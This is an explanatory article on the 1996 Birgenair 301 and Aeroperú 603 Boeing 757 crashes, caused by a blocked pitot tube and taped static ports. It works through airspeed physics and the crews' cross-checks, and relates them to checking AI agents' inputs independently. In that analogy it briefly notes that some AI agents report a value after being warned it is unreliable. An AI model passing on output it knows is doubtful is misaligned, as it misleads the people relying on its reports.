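# What the Birgenair 301 and Aeroperú 603 accidents show about cross-checking the inputs of AI systems

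## How aircraft measure speed and height, and what makes a fault silent

In 1996 two Boeing 757 airliners, Birgenair flight 301 and Aeroperú flight 603, crashed after blockages in the openings that sense air pressure gave the crews and the automation plausible but wrong readings. AI systems also act on inputs from elsewhere, such as search results, database records and camera images, which can be plausible but wrong too. Do such systems need checks against independent sources, and can engineers build those checks?

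Aircraft are a good place to start because the physics is simple enough to work out by hand, including the exact error a given blockage produces.

### Two pressures

An airliner works out its speed and height from two air pressures. Static pressure is the pressure of the surrounding air. The aircraft measures it through static ports, small holes flush with the side of the fuselage, which the air flows past rather than into. Pitot pressure is measured with a pitot tube, which points forward and brings the oncoming air to rest. It equals the static pressure plus the dynamic pressure, which is due to the aircraft's motion through the air. When the aircraft stands still in calm air, the two readings are the same.

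An altimeter measures height from static pressure alone. Air pressure falls as an aircraft climbs, by about one inch of mercury for every 1,000 feet near the ground, so the altimeter is a barometer with a scale in feet. *Flight Instruments*, a chapter in a US Federal Aviation Administration handbook for pilots, describes the mechanical version, in which a stack of sealed wafers expands as the outside pressure drops and a linkage turns the expansion into movement of the needles.

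Speed comes from the difference between the two pressures. Bernoulli's equation, which holds for air at low speeds, makes the dynamic pressure equal to half the air's density times the square of the speed. NASA's *Pitot*, a teaching page on the instrument, rearranges this to give the speed. With the density fixed at its standard sea-level value, the result is the formula behind the airspeed indicator:

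$$V = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(p_{\text{pitot}} - p_{\text{static}})}{\rho_0}}$$

Here $\rho_0$ is 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre. Real air thins with height, so the indicated airspeed falls below the true speed through the air by roughly 2 percent for each 1,000 feet. Pilots want this difference because the forces on an aircraft depend on dynamic pressure, as Embry-Riddle's *Airspeed Definitions & Measurement* explains. A wing therefore stalls, meaning that it loses much of its lift, at about the same indicated speed at any height. Without the indicated speed, a pilot lacks the usual measure of how close the aircraft is to a stall.

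At airliner speeds the air also compresses as it comes to rest in the tube, and the simple formula then gives slightly too high a figure. Benner and Sawyer (1973), in *Revised Tables of Airspeed, Altitude, and Mach Number*, set out the compressible relation that manufacturers use for calibration. Solved for speed, it is

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{7\,p_0}{\rho_0}\left[\left(1+\frac{p_{\text{pitot}} - p_{\text{static}}}{p_0}\right)^{2/7}-1\right]}$$

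where $p_0$ is standard sea-level pressure, 101,325 pascals. The correction is small: at 250 knots (nautical miles per hour) the simple formula is four or five knots too high. Both versions use nothing except the pressure difference and some constants, so an error in either pressure goes straight into the speed.

At 250 knots the dynamic pressure is about 10,500 pascals, a tenth of an atmosphere. A climb of 3,000 feet from sea level lowers the static pressure by almost exactly the same amount. A change of height can therefore be mistaken for a change of speed, and an airliner climbs thousands of feet within minutes of take-off.

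### What a blockage does to the readings

If mud or ice blocks both the front of a pitot tube and the small drain hole behind it, the pressure inside stays at whatever it was at that moment. The formula then subtracts the outside static pressure, which depends on height, from this constant pressure, so the result no longer depends on the aircraft's actual speed.

If the pitot tube becomes sealed on the ground, the trapped pressure equals the static pressure there, and the airspeed indicator stays at zero during the take-off run however fast the aircraft is moving. As the aircraft climbs, the static pressure falls and the indicator starts to show a speed. In a standard atmosphere, with the tube sealed at sea level, the compressible formula gives 148 knots at 1,000 feet, 250 knots at 3,000 feet and 315 knots at 5,000 feet. The reading now depends only on altitude, so it rises in a climb and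 falls in a descent, whether the aircraft is flying fast or is about to stall.

Flight data support the calculation. The FAA's *Birgenair Flight ALW 301, TC-GEN*, a study of the accident, gives the captain's indicated airspeed as 327 knots at 5,344 feet and 352 knots at 6,688 feet. For a tube sealed at standard sea-level pressure, the calculation uses height alone and predicts 324 and 357 knots, both within five knots of the captain's readings.

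Blocked static ports affect more readings, because height and speed are both calculated from static pressure. If the seal is perfect, the altimeter freezes at the height where the blockage happened. But tape or paper over a port usually leaks a little, so the pressure in the line lags behind the outside pressure. In a climb, the line pressure is too high for the height. The altimeter then reads too low, and so does the airspeed indicator, because it subtracts too much static pressure. In a descent, the line pressure is too low for the height, and both instruments read too high.

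The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the same account six weeks after Aeroperú 603. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1996) states that a partial blockage makes both readings "too low while climbing and too high while descending", by an amount that depends on the leakage.

A simple model shows how large the errors can get. If air leaks through the blockage at a rate proportional to the pressure difference across it, the altimeter in a steady climb eventually lags the true height by the climb rate multiplied by the leak's time constant. With a time constant of 30 seconds and a climb of 2,000 feet per minute, the lag is 1,000 feet. The table applies that lag to an aircraft passing 2,000 feet at a correct indicated speed of 250 knots, and compares the result with that of a sealed pitot tube.

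| State of the system at 2,000 feet and 250 knots | Altimeter | Airspeed indicator |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2,000 ft | 250 kn |
| Pitot tube sealed at sea level | 2,000 ft | 207 kn |
| Static ports partly blocked, climbing | 1,000 ft | 205 kn |
| Static ports partly blocked, descending | 3,000 ft | 286 kn |

None of these figures would look odd on an instrument panel. Two different faults also give nearly the same false speed, so a pilot could not tell them apart from the airspeed indicator alone. The altimeter reading differs between them, but the pilot would need another source of height to know that the altimeter was wrong. In this model, the static error also fades once the aircraft levels off, as the line pressure catches up with the outside pressure, and returns with the next change of height.

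### The instruments of the Boeing 757

The 757 has three sets of airspeed and altitude indicators, one for the captain, one for the first officer and a standby set on the centre panel. According to the NTSB, the two pilots' sets have separate pitot probes, static ports and air data computers. The computers calculate speed and height from the air pressure at the probes and ports. The standby airspeed indicator has its own pitot probe and static ports and works directly from air pressure, without a computer.

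*The B757 Air Data System* (Ladkin, 1996) reproduces the description in the aircraft's operations manual. The left computer supplies the captain's instruments and the right computer the first officer's, and either pilot can switch to the other computer. Each computer also supplies other systems, including the autopilot, the flight management computer, the ground proximity warning system, the flight data recorder and the air traffic control equipment, which reports the aircraft's altitude to the ground. One false pressure can therefore affect several systems. A person who finds the same number in two of them may take the match for confirmation, even though both numbers came from the same hole in the fuselage.

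Some devices on board do not rely on these pressures:

- Angle-of-attack vanes measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. A wing stalls when that angle grows too large, and the vanes drive the stick shaker, the stall warning that vibrates the control column. The FAA stresses that airspeed plays no part in triggering it.
- The radio altimeter times the echo of a radio signal from the ground below. It works only at low heights, up to roughly 2,500 feet.
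- The inertial reference systems use gyroscopes and accelerometers to track the aircraft's movement, and from this they give its speed over the ground.

These are imperfect substitutes. A vane measures an angle rather than a speed, the radio altimeter measures height above the terrain rather than above sea level, and ground speed differs from airspeed by the wind. Some systems with "inertial" in their names also depend on the static ports. The manual lists the inertial systems among the users of air data, and the 757's vertical speed indicators use both an inertial system and an air data computer.

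### Silent faults, channels and checks

A silent fault produces a well-formed, plausible but wrong value with no error signal. A loud fault is easy to notice because it produces, for example, a dead instrument, a black image or an error message. A small hardware detail can determine which kind occurs. If a pitot tube's opening clogs but its drain hole stays clear, the trapped air escapes, and the FAA notes that the indicated speed quickly drops to zero, which a pilot in flight will recognize as wrong. If the drain hole clogs too, the indicator keeps showing believable speeds. A single fault can also change from loud to silent, as happens with a tube sealed on the ground when the aircraft leaves the runway.

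Warning systems tend to be designed for faults that make a signal obviously bad. The 757's air data instruments show a flag when a signal is unreliable, but a sealed tube delivers a steady, valid pressure to a working computer, so no flag appears. Pilots can then mistake the absence of a flag for evidence that the reading is correct. The NTSB reported that in an incident near Baltimore, pilots suspected the captain's air data computer but did not switch to the other source, because no failure flags had appeared on the captain's airspeed indicator.

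If the faulty equipment gives no sign, the evidence has to come from somewhere else. A *channel* is one path from the world to a decision, running from the physical source through sensor and computer to the value that a person or machine uses. The captain's airspeed is the end of one channel, which starts at the captain's pitot tube and static ports. An *independent channel* shares no component or source with the one under examination, so one fault cannot corrupt both. The first officer's airspeed is independent of the captain's if the fault is an insect nest in one pitot tube. The captain's display and an autopilot that takes its speed from the same computer are not independent, even if they agree. Separate hardware does not guarantee independence either, since one worker can tape over every static port on the aircraft.

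A *plausibility check* tests whether a value is possible, given physical limits, other values or other channels. A rule that rejects zero airspeed in flight is a very crude check. A sealed tube passes it once the aircraft has climbed a few hundred feet, because the indicated airspeed is no longer zero. A comparison with ground speed is much harder to pass. An indicated 350 knots at 7,000 feet means about 400 knots through the air. If the inertial system shows 250 knots over the ground, either the aircraft is flying into a 150-knot headwind or one of the speeds is wrong. The usual uncertainty about the wind is small compared with that gap, so even a rough independent measurement can expose a precise but false one. Working out which speed is wrong is often harder than detecting that they disagree.

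These terms also apply to AI systems, with tool results in place of instrument readings. An *AI agent* is a language model that works in steps by calling *tools*, which are outside functions such as a web search, a database query or a piece of code. An ordinary program called the *harness* runs each call and passes the result back to the model. These results are the agent's inputs, and often its only information about the state of the world. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) makes the same distinction between faults in agents. A timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter gives the model an error message. A corrupted result keeps its type and shape, but its content is wrong because a number has moved by 20 to 60 percent or a list has lost an item.

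A robot's inputs, like an aircraft's, are physical measurements. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the cup", into robot movements. Many robots also supply readings of their joint positions and how far the gripper is open. A camera knocked a few degrees to one side still produces a sharp picture, and a joint sensor with a constant offset still gives readings in the normal range.

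## Birgenair 301: one false airspeed and two correct ones

Birgenair 301 left Puerto Plata, in the Dominican Republic, late on 6 February 1996, carrying 176 passengers and 13 crew to Germany. About five minutes after starting its take-off run, it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 189 people on board. The country's accident board, the Junta Investigadora de Accidentes Aéreos (JIAA), worked mainly from the voice and data recorders, which a remotely operated US Navy vehicle retrieved from a depth of 7,200 feet. The JIAA's *Final Aviation Accident Report* sets the pilots' words beside the aircraft's height, attitude and speed. The data recorder stored the captain's airspeed and the ground speed but not the first officer's airspeed, so the only evidence for that reading is what the first officer said aloud.

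### The blocked tube

According to the final report, the aircraft had stood idle at Puerto Plata for 20 days before the flight. *Birgen Air B757 Accident* (1996), a March statement from the Dominican civil aviation authority (DGAC) signed by the head of the same investigating board, dates the previous flight to 23 January, 14 days before. The investigators believed that ground staff had left the pitot tubes uncovered for at least part of the time the aircraft was idle. Nobody did the pitot-static test that Boeing recommended after so long on the ground.

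The wreckage stayed on the seabed, so nobody ever examined the tube. The JIAA thought mud or debris from a small insect had probably blocked it, and the FAA says the insect was likely the black and yellow mud dauber, a wasp that builds mud nests in small holes. This is an inference from the uncovered tubes and the local insects, but a reasonable one. When several aircraft at London Heathrow had pitot and static problems in the summer of 2021, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) traced the problems to wasps and bees nesting in the probes.

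The evidence that the tube was blocked is much better. The captain's recorded airspeeds matched Boeing's calculations for a blocked tube, and when investigators reproduced the blockage in a 757 simulator, the overspeed and stall warnings came on in a pattern similar to that of the real flight.

### From a loud fault to a silent one

At 03:42:23 UTC (23:42 local time) the first officer called "Eighty knots", a routine take-off call that lets the pilots compare their instruments. The captain answered "Checked", and two seconds later said that his airspeed indicator was not working. The first officer's indicator was working. The captain told him to call out the speeds and continued the take-off.

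The fault was obvious at this point, and the crew had noticed it within seconds. Standard procedure was to stop. The aircraft needed only 2,280 feet to stop from 80 knots, and the runway was more than 10,000 feet long. Nine seconds after the captain reported the fault, the first officer called V1, the highest speed at which a crew can safely abandon a take-off. The JIAA calculated that even then there was enough runway left to stop.

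At 03:43:00, as the aircraft passed 576 feet, the captain said "It began to operate." But the tube was still blocked, and the indicator was now responding to the aircraft's height. The investigators concluded that this apparently normal reading led the captain to underestimate the earlier disagreement.

The trapped-pressure calculation can be worked through for any height. In the standard atmosphere, the static pressure at a height of $h$ feet is

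$$p_{\text{static}} = p_0\,(1 - 6.8756\times10^{-6}\,h)^{5.2559}$$

At 5,344 feet this gives 83,230 pascals. If the tube still holds the sea-level pressure of 101,325 pascals, the difference is about 18,100 pascals, or 0.1786 of $p_0$. The compressible formula then gives

$$V = \sqrt{579{,}000\,\left(1.1786^{2/7}-1\right)} \approx 167 \text{ metres per second} \approx 324 \text{ knots}$$

where 579,000 is the value of $7p_0/\rho_0$ in metric units. The same steps at the other heights in the JIAA's account give the following:

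| Height | Calculated false airspeed | Recorded speed |
|---|---|---|
| 576 ft | 113 kn | 121 kn |
| 3,500 ft | 269 kn | 273 kn |
| 4,300 ft | 295 kn | 300 kn |
| 5,344 ft | 324 kn | 327 kn |
| 6,688 ft | 357 kn | 352 kn |
| 7,040 ft | 365 kn | 349 kn |
| 7,132 ft | 367 kn | 323 kn |

The first two recorded figures are probably the captain's airspeed, though the JIAA labels them as ground speeds. The first officer had called 120 knots on the runway half a minute before the aircraft reached 576 feet, and the aircraft had been accelerating since. Both recorded figures also fit the formula.

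The simple model matches the false rise in airspeed to within eight knots up to 6,688 feet. It then overshoots by 16 knots at 7,040 feet and by 44 knots at 7,132 feet, where the stall warning began. Air leaking past the obstruction would lower the reading in this way, but no one can confirm this without the tube.

The captain's indicator read too low just after take-off and far too high two minutes later, so at some point in between it must have shown the correct speed. Anyone who compared the two pilots' airspeeds at that moment would have found that they agreed, even though one pitot tube was still completely blocked.

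### What the autopilot did with the false speed

At 03:44:07, at about 3,500 feet, the captain asked for the centre autopilot, one of three on the 757. *Five Observations on Crew Behavior* (Ladkin, 1996) quotes Boeing's explanation that the left and centre autopilots normally take their air data from the left computer, which also supplies the captain's display, while the right autopilot uses the right computer. The centre autopilot was therefore flying on the same false airspeed that the captain saw. The right autopilot, which used data from the first officer's pitot tube, was off.

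The crew had selected vertical navigation (VNAV) mode. In a climb, this mode keeps the engines at a fixed thrust and controls speed with the angle of the nose. The autopilot lowers the nose if the aircraft is too slow and raises it if the aircraft is too fast. Raising the nose puts more of the thrust into climbing, so the speed drops. With a working pitot tube, the airspeed reading soon drops too, and the system corrects itself.

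With the tube sealed, the airspeed reading depended only on height. The autopilot raised the nose to slow the aircraft, but this kept it climbing, which increased the reading further, so the autopilot raised the nose again. Each nose-up command reduced the real speed without bringing the displayed speed down to its target.

The nose was about 14 degrees above the horizon by 4,300 feet and 15.1 degrees above it at 5,344 feet. At that point the captain's indicator showed 327 knots, while the first officer reported 200 knots and falling. At 03:45:28, at 6,688 feet, the captain's reading reached 352 knots and set off the overspeed warning. The ground speed was 199 knots. Allowing for the thinner air at that height, the captain's reading and the ground speed could both be right only in a headwind of more than 180 knots, and the wind at the airport was 10 knots.

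### Five indications and a switch

The cockpit had five indications of speed. These are their readings about 40 seconds before the overspeed warning, when the two pilots compared what they saw:

| Indication | Where its data came from | Reading near 5,344 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Captain's airspeed | Blocked pitot tube, left air data computer | 327 kn |
| First officer's airspeed | Separate pitot tube, right air data computer | 200 kn, falling |
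| Standby airspeed | A third pitot tube, no computer | Not recorded; both pilots called it correct |
| Ground speed, captain's screen | Inertial reference units | About 212 kn |
| Ground speed, first officer's screen | Inertial reference units | About 212 kn |

An indicated airspeed of 200 knots at that height corresponds to a true airspeed of about 217 knots, which fits a ground speed of 212 knots and a light headwind. The ground speed came from a system that used no pitot tube, and it supported the first officer's reading. Ground radar did too. According to the DGAC, it showed the aircraft at under 220 knots when the captain's indicator was above 350.

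The captain also had a switch to the first officer's air data computer, marked as the alternate source, but did not use it. The NTSB concluded that using it would have removed the false reading, prevented the overspeed warning and ended much of the confusion.

That is probably right about the display, but a later flight suggests that the autopilot could have remained a problem. AAIB (2009) investigated a 757 that left Accra, Ghana, with the remains of a beetle-like creature in its left pitot system. The captain noticed on the runway that his airspeed indicator wasn't working, but took off anyway. In the climb the crew used the right autopilot, and at about 18,000 feet the captain selected the alternate source, believing that this had isolated the faulty computer. His displayed speed fell at once from 350 to 280 knots. But the flight management computers, which supply the commands for VNAV,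 still took their speed from the left air data computer. They were designed to switch sources if that computer failed, but a blocked tube might not count as a failure. When VNAV became active at 31,600 feet, the false speed again led to a nose-up command. The co-pilot saw the climb rate rising and the speed falling, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft returned safely.

If Birgenair's 757 had the same arrangement, the switch would have given the captain a correct airspeed while VNAV kept using the false one. He would at least have seen the speed falling. To remove the fault completely, the crew would have had to know every system that used the left computer, or disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

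### Why noticing did not help

The aircraft did have an automatic cross-check. A computer that adjusted the flight controls for speed compared the captain's and first officer's airspeeds, and reacted when they differed by 10 knots for five seconds. As the aircraft passed 4,700 feet, this check produced two messages, "RUDDER RATIO" and "MACH/SPD TRIM", which named side effects of the airspeed disagreement but not the disagreement itself. Both were advisories, the lowest level of alert, shown in white text with no sound. Boeing's manual told pilots that the first meant avoiding abrupt use of the rudder and observing some limits on landing, and that the second required no action. According to the NTSB, the manual did not explain that the two together meant an airspeed disagreement.

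On the 757, the pilots had to work out for themselves what the messages meant. The NTSB pointed to two aircraft from other manufacturers that had clearer warnings. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 showed an amber airspeed caution when its indicators disagreed, and the Fokker 100 displayed "COMPARE SPEED" when they differed by 10 knots.

The pilots quickly saw that something was wrong. The captain read the messages aloud at 03:44:25 and said that there were problems. Twenty seconds later the first officer reported 200 knots and decreasing. The captain replied, "Both of them are wrong, what can we do?" With only two readings, this was plausible, because a gap of more than 100 knots proves that at least one is false but not which. Engineers call finding that some channel is wrong *detection*, and the next step, finding which one, *isolation*.

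The crew also had what they needed for the second step. Five seconds after rejecting both readings, the captain said "Alternate is correct", and the first officer agreed. The JIAA took them to mean the standby indicator. If it was working, its reading would have been close to the first officer's and far from the captain's. Comparing the three would have identified the bad channel, but nobody did. The captain suggested that faults were normal after so long on the ground, said "We don't believe them" about the messages, and turned to the circuit breakers. Recognizing that a value is doubtful and ceasing to rely on it are separate steps. This is also true for AI agents, some of which report a value after a warning that it is unreliable.

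The overspeed warning then sounded. It used airspeed from the same blocked tube as the captain's display, so it added no evidence, but a pilot who did not know this could easily have taken the alarm and the reading as confirming each other. The captain first dismissed the warning ("it's no matter") and had its circuit breaker pulled to stop the noise. A second later the first officer said the speed was now 350 knots.

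The crew's next actions were suited to an aircraft flying too fast. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Erroneous Airspeed Indications Cited in Boeing 757 Control Loss* (1999), which draws on the official report, they switched the autopilot out of VNAV at 03:45:46, disengaged the automatic throttle, cut the power and moved the control column back. The nose rose to 18 degrees. The autopilot had already used up most of the margin above the stall, and the pilots' actions removed the rest. Learmount, in *Flight International*, put the stalling speed in that configuration at close to 160 knots.

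The stick shaker started at 03:45:52, 24 seconds after the overspeed warning. The two alarms required opposite responses. A pilot slows an aircraft by reducing power or raising the nose, and recovers from a stall by lowering the nose and adding power. Only the stick shaker was independent of the blocked tube, and the FAA thought the crew seemed unaware of this.

### The stall and the probable cause

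The stick shaker continued for the remaining 85 seconds of the recording. The crew restored the power within five seconds, but the nose rose to 21 degrees and the autopilot disconnected when it reached the limit of its authority. For almost a minute after that, the aircraft descended with its nose still up. The first officer said "Nose down" once. The relief captain, a third pilot on board because the trip was long, twice said "ADI", the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude, and the investigators took this as a hint to lower the nose. At 03:46:31 the crew cut the power on both engines again. Twelve seconds later the first officer announced that he was selecting altitude hold, an autopilot function that could no longer work because the autopilot was off. The crew raised the power on both engines at 03:46:57, but two seconds later the left engine dropped back to low power while the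 right one stayed at high power, and the aircraft fell into the sea.

The JIAA concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to recognize the stick shaker as a stall warning and to carry out the recovery procedure. It listed the blocked tube as a contributing factor, along with poor training, the crew's weak knowledge of the aircraft and the missed maintenance. Birgenair did not train its pilots in crew resource management, the methods a crew uses to share information and divide work.

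The board's main argument for putting the crew's response first was that the aircraft could still fly. The investigators judged that the crew could have recovered completely at the time of the overspeed warning by lowering the nose, and in a simulator a 757 recovered from a similar stall with full power and normal control movements. Boeing's engineers told them that they had once entered a similar situation by accident during development flights and had also recovered. These recoveries show that the aircraft was recoverable, but they are weaker evidence about what a surprised crew could have managed at night over water, because investigators in a simulator know which instrument is wrong and test pilots expect stalls.

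The sources also disagree about how much help the airline had given its crew. The JIAA pointed to a section of Birgenair's operations manual that listed nose angles and power settings for a safe climb, cruise and landing with an untrustworthy airspeed indicator. The NTSB found no procedure there like those of American Airlines and Delta, which required pilots to select the alternate source if one indicator was unreliable. Both findings can be true, because a list of safe settings helps a crew that has already decided to distrust its airspeed, but not one that is trying to work out which of three indicators to believe. The FAA adds that Birgenair had put a paragraph on unreliable airspeed into its training manual eight months earlier, and that the investigators could not establish whether this crew had been briefed on it.

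The JIAA made nine recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. In the first four, it asked for a note to pilots on what the two advisories meant together, a proper caution for a false airspeed, a procedure in Boeing's manual for finding and eliminating one, and checks that airlines had adopted that procedure. Boeing later added an alert for disagreeing airspeeds and a checklist. The other five recommendations concerned training, including simulator practice with a blocked pitot tube and a requirement for crew resource management. The JIAA did not ask for another airspeed sensor. The aircraft already had two working ones, and the crew needed only to compare all three readings and fly by the two correct ones.

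## Aeroperú 603: every altimeter wrong from the same cause

Eight months after the Birgenair accident, the pilots of Aeroperú 603, another Boeing 757, did compare their instruments. They also switched to the other air data computer and asked air traffic control for their altitude, but all of these checks depended on the same faulty pressure readings.

Aeroperú flight 603 took off from Lima for Santiago, Chile, at 00:42 local time on 2 October 1996, with 61 passengers and nine crew. It hit the Pacific 29 minutes later, killing everyone aboard. Peru's General Directorate of Air Transport investigated and issued its report that December. SKYbrary's *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996* summarizes the findings, and Albright, a pilot who writes accident case studies, reproduces an English translation of the cockpit voice recording.

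### Tape on three static ports

The aircraft had just come out of maintenance. Mechanics had replaced a hydraulic pump and, after a bird strike, two fan blades. Workers had then polished the fuselage. The procedure in Boeing's manual was to tape moisture-resistant paper over the static ports before polishing, to keep dirt and polish out. According to the NTSB, Aeroperú's staff used masking tape instead. They did not remove all of it afterwards.

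When salvagers raised part of the wreckage, masking tape still covered the three static ports on the left side. Ladkin (1996) reported in November that investigators had not found the right-hand ports, so it was unknown whether tape covered those too. SKYbrary's summary describes tape on all the ports, but the physical evidence does not establish that.

The tape on the left side of the fuselage was enough to affect every pressure instrument, because each of the 757's three pitot-static systems has a static port on either side, joined by a tube. Ladkin compared this with a 1983 incident in which a mechanic fitted the wrong oil seals to all three engines of an Eastern Airlines L-1011. All three engines lost oil on the next flight, though the crew got back to Miami.

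Several people should have found the tape. The maintenance department had its own quality control. A supervisor and a line chief handled the aircraft before the crew did, and the captain inspected the outside before the flight. According to Albright, the ports were about 15 feet above the ground and the tape matched the colour of the surrounding metal. The airline's written pre-flight checks did not specifically mention the static ports. The inspections were less independent than they appeared, because they all relied on somebody noticing the same small pieces of tape.

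The NTSB addressed this weakness first, in an urgent recommendation on 15 November 1996. It asked the FAA to amend every aircraft maintenance manual so that operators would cover static ports only with standardized, highly conspicuous covers carrying warning flags. McDonnell Douglas and Airbus already supplied such covers, and at least one US airline attached a coloured streamer to its tape. CASA, the Australian regulator, gives similar advice in *static and venturi care*, which recommends a big X of black or contrasting tape and warns against small pieces of masking tape because people forget them. SKYbrary's *SE175* (2022) lists visible tags and a specific preflight check for them as a completed industry safety measure.

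A flag can draw attention to an otherwise unnoticed fault while the aircraft is still on the ground, but only if somebody sees it. Napier-Sewell (2023) describes a Qantas Boeing 787 that flew with tape over static ports on its engine cowlings. The tape had a metre-long warning tail, but staff had stuck the tail down, as Boeing recommended, so that strong winds would not tear it off.

### From stuck altimeters to "now we are OK"

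The take-off run seemed normal. At 00:41:47 the captain called eighty knots, and the first officer, who was flying, answered "Checked". The same check had revealed Birgenair's blocked pitot tube, but it cannot reveal a blocked static port, because on the runway the trapped pressure equals the pressure outside.

At 00:42:12, just after the aircraft left the ground, the first officer said the altimeters were stuck, and then that it was "all of them". A windshear warning sounded three times although the air was calm. The tower controller saw the aircraft level off abruptly at about 300 feet before it climbed into the cloud. There was no moon above the cloud, and the sea below was dark.

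During the climb, the blocked ports made both height and speed read too low. The captain saw no climb on his altimeter, said they were descending and repeatedly told the first officer to go up. The first officer answered that he was climbing and kept asking about the speed. The "RUDDER RATIO" and "MACH/SPD TRIM" advisories that had puzzled Birgenair's crew also appeared repeatedly during the flight. Separate pieces of tape covered the two systems' ports, and the systems could easily have leaked at different rates, so the automatic comparison that triggers these messages may have been detecting a difference between two wrong speeds.

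At 00:46:46 the first officer reported that every airspeed indicator read zero. Ten seconds later the controller gave the aircraft's height as 6,000 feet. These two readings give a rough estimate of the altitude error. An airspeed indicator reads zero when the pressure in the static line is at least as high as the pressure in the pitot tube. If the static line held the pressure of 6,000 feet and the aircraft's correct indicated airspeed was 200 knots, the aircraft must have been at about 8,200 feet or higher. The altimeter readings and the controller's figure would then have been at least 2,200 feet too low.

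A speed of zero in flight is an obvious fault, and the crew knew their instruments had failed. The fault then became harder to notice. At 00:49:19 the captain said the instruments were showing speed again, probably because the climb had slowed and air leaking past the tape had begun to equalize the pressure. The first officer had selected the alternate air data source about a minute earlier, so the pilots could easily have thought the switch had fixed the problem. At 00:50:14 they agreed they were OK.

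The next report from the ground also seemed to match the instruments. The controller gave 12,000 feet and a ground speed of 310 knots, while the first officer read back 12,000 feet and an airspeed of 230 knots. At that height, an indicated airspeed of 230 knots is a true airspeed of about 276 knots, so a tailwind of 34 knots would explain the difference. Even comparing the airspeed with an independent speed did not reveal the error at this point, because it was small enough to be mistaken for the effect of wind.

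### Checks that shared the fault

The pilots compared their instruments several times. At 00:52:32, when the first officer doubted a reading of 330, the captain answered that the indicators were even. At 00:57:05, the first officer said that all three speed indicators were OK. But tape covered the left port of each system, so matching readings did not show that any of them was right.

According to the NTSB, however, the first officer's airspeed reading fell low enough for a stall warning later in the descent, while the captain's still showed more than 350 knots. If so, the displays did disagree for a time. But the crew could not use a third display to tell which was right, as Birgenair's crew could have, because the standby instruments also drew on a taped port.

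Switching the air data source could not help either, because the other side's computer also took its readings from a taped port. The first officer tried it at 00:48 and saw "nothing" change. When the captain switched his own display at 00:52, the first officer said it had made things worse, and the captain called for basic instruments.

Peru's transport minister blamed a computer failure soon after the crash. Ladkin argued against this before anyone had found the tape, reasoning that almost no computer fault could bring down a 757 by itself. The taped ports supported his argument, because the air data computers were working but had received a wrong pressure and converted it into wrong heights and speeds.

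The pilots' only remaining source was the controller, who was on the ground with a radar screen. They first asked him to confirm their height at 00:46:07, when their altimeters read 4,000 feet, and he did. He gave or confirmed a height at least six more times during the flight, each time close to what the pilots were reading.

Those heights came from the aircraft's *transponder*, not from a radar measurement. A transponder is a radio that answers signals from the ground with data about the flight, including its altitude. It gets the altitude from the aircraft's own air data system, which relies on the static ports, so the controller was giving the crew the same altitude reading they already had.

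The ground speed the controller reported, however, came from the movement of the aircraft's echo across the radar screen, which does not depend on the static ports. He was therefore giving the crew a false height and a roughly correct speed, often in the same message. At 00:58:37 he gave 10,700 feet and a ground speed of 280 knots. The captain answered "perfect", but the first officer objected that their indicators showed 350 knots. At 10,700 feet, 350 knots indicated is about 405 knots through the air, so both speeds could be right only with a headwind of about 125 knots.

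### Overspeed, stall and terrain warnings

By then the captain had pulled both engines back to idle and extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that add drag, because the aircraft seemed to be flying too fast. The overspeed warning was sounding, but it used the same false airspeed as the displays. The aircraft was actually slowing down, and at 00:59:27 the stick shaker came on.

At 01:00:19 the first officer said they were stalling. The captain replied, "We are not stalling! It's fictitious". When the first officer asked why the stick shaker was going off if they weren't stalling, the captain answered that they were holding 9,500 feet even with the speed brakes out.

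The captain's reasoning was sensible if the altimeter was right. An aircraft that is stalling with idle engines loses height, and the altimeter showed no loss. The crew had also heard a windshear warning in calm air and seen two advisories they could not explain, so another false alarm would not have surprised them. But the stick shaker used the angle-of-attack vanes, which do not depend on the static ports, so it was still working when the captain rejected its warning because of the faulty altimeter.

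The captain noticed that the readings made no physical sense. With idle engines and speed brakes extended, an aircraft has to lose height or speed, and usually both, but the displays showed a steady height and a high speed. At 00:57:42 he said that this could not be, and that the source of the instruments' data had a problem. This was a good plausibility check with a correct conclusion, but he kept using the altimeter.

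At 01:02:44 the ground proximity warning system, which uses a radio altimeter to measure height above the surface, began to call "Too low, terrain". It gave this warning 22 times in 45 seconds. The first officer told the controller about the alarm and said they were supposed to be at 10,000 feet. The controller answered that they were at 10,000 feet and over the sea. The investigators concluded that the captain believed the terrain warnings were false because they contradicted his altimeter reading, which the controller had confirmed several times.

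The aircraft's height at that moment is uncertain. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996* reports that the crew was trying to hold 4,000 feet at 01:04. Albright quotes a manual saying that, in a later version of the warning system, this alert works only below 1,000 feet. Either way, the aircraft was thousands of feet lower than the altimeters showed.

Soon afterwards, the crew reported an indicated airspeed of 370 knots, and the controller gave their ground speed as 220 knots. For both figures to be correct at the displayed height of about 10,000 feet, the aircraft would have needed a headwind of roughly 200 knots. The stall warning eventually stopped. From 01:05 the aircraft descended steadily towards the sea while the first officer worked through checklists and remarked that only the artificial horizons were still correct.

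At 01:10:13 the first officer asked for the altitude again. The controller answered 9,700 feet at 01:10:18, as the terrain warning sounded again in the cockpit. The controller then asked what altitude the aircraft's instruments showed and whether the crew could see anything outside. The first officer said 9,700, mentioned the terrain warning and asked whether the controller was sure he had them on radar. At 01:10:57, 39 seconds after the controller gave the altitude, the left wing and engine hit the water. The aircraft bounced a few hundred feet into the air, rolled upside down and hit the sea again about 18 seconds later.

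At impact the captain's instruments read approximately 9,500 feet and 450 knots. RVS's *The Aeroperu B757 Accident* adds that the altimeters recovered from the wreck had stuck at over 9,000 feet. One false pressure can account for both of the captain's readings. The standard pressure at 9,500 feet is 0.701 of the sea-level value. An aircraft flying at 260 knots just above the sea, the speed that Aviation Safety Network gives for the first impact, has a pitot pressure of 1.112 times that value. The difference is 0.411, and the compressible formula then gives

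$$V = \sqrt{579{,}000\,\left(1.411^{2/7}-1\right)} \approx 245 \text{ metres per second} \approx 475 \text{ knots}$$

The captain's reading of 450 knots would correspond to a real speed of about 200 knots, which is plausible for an aircraft that had already hit the water once.

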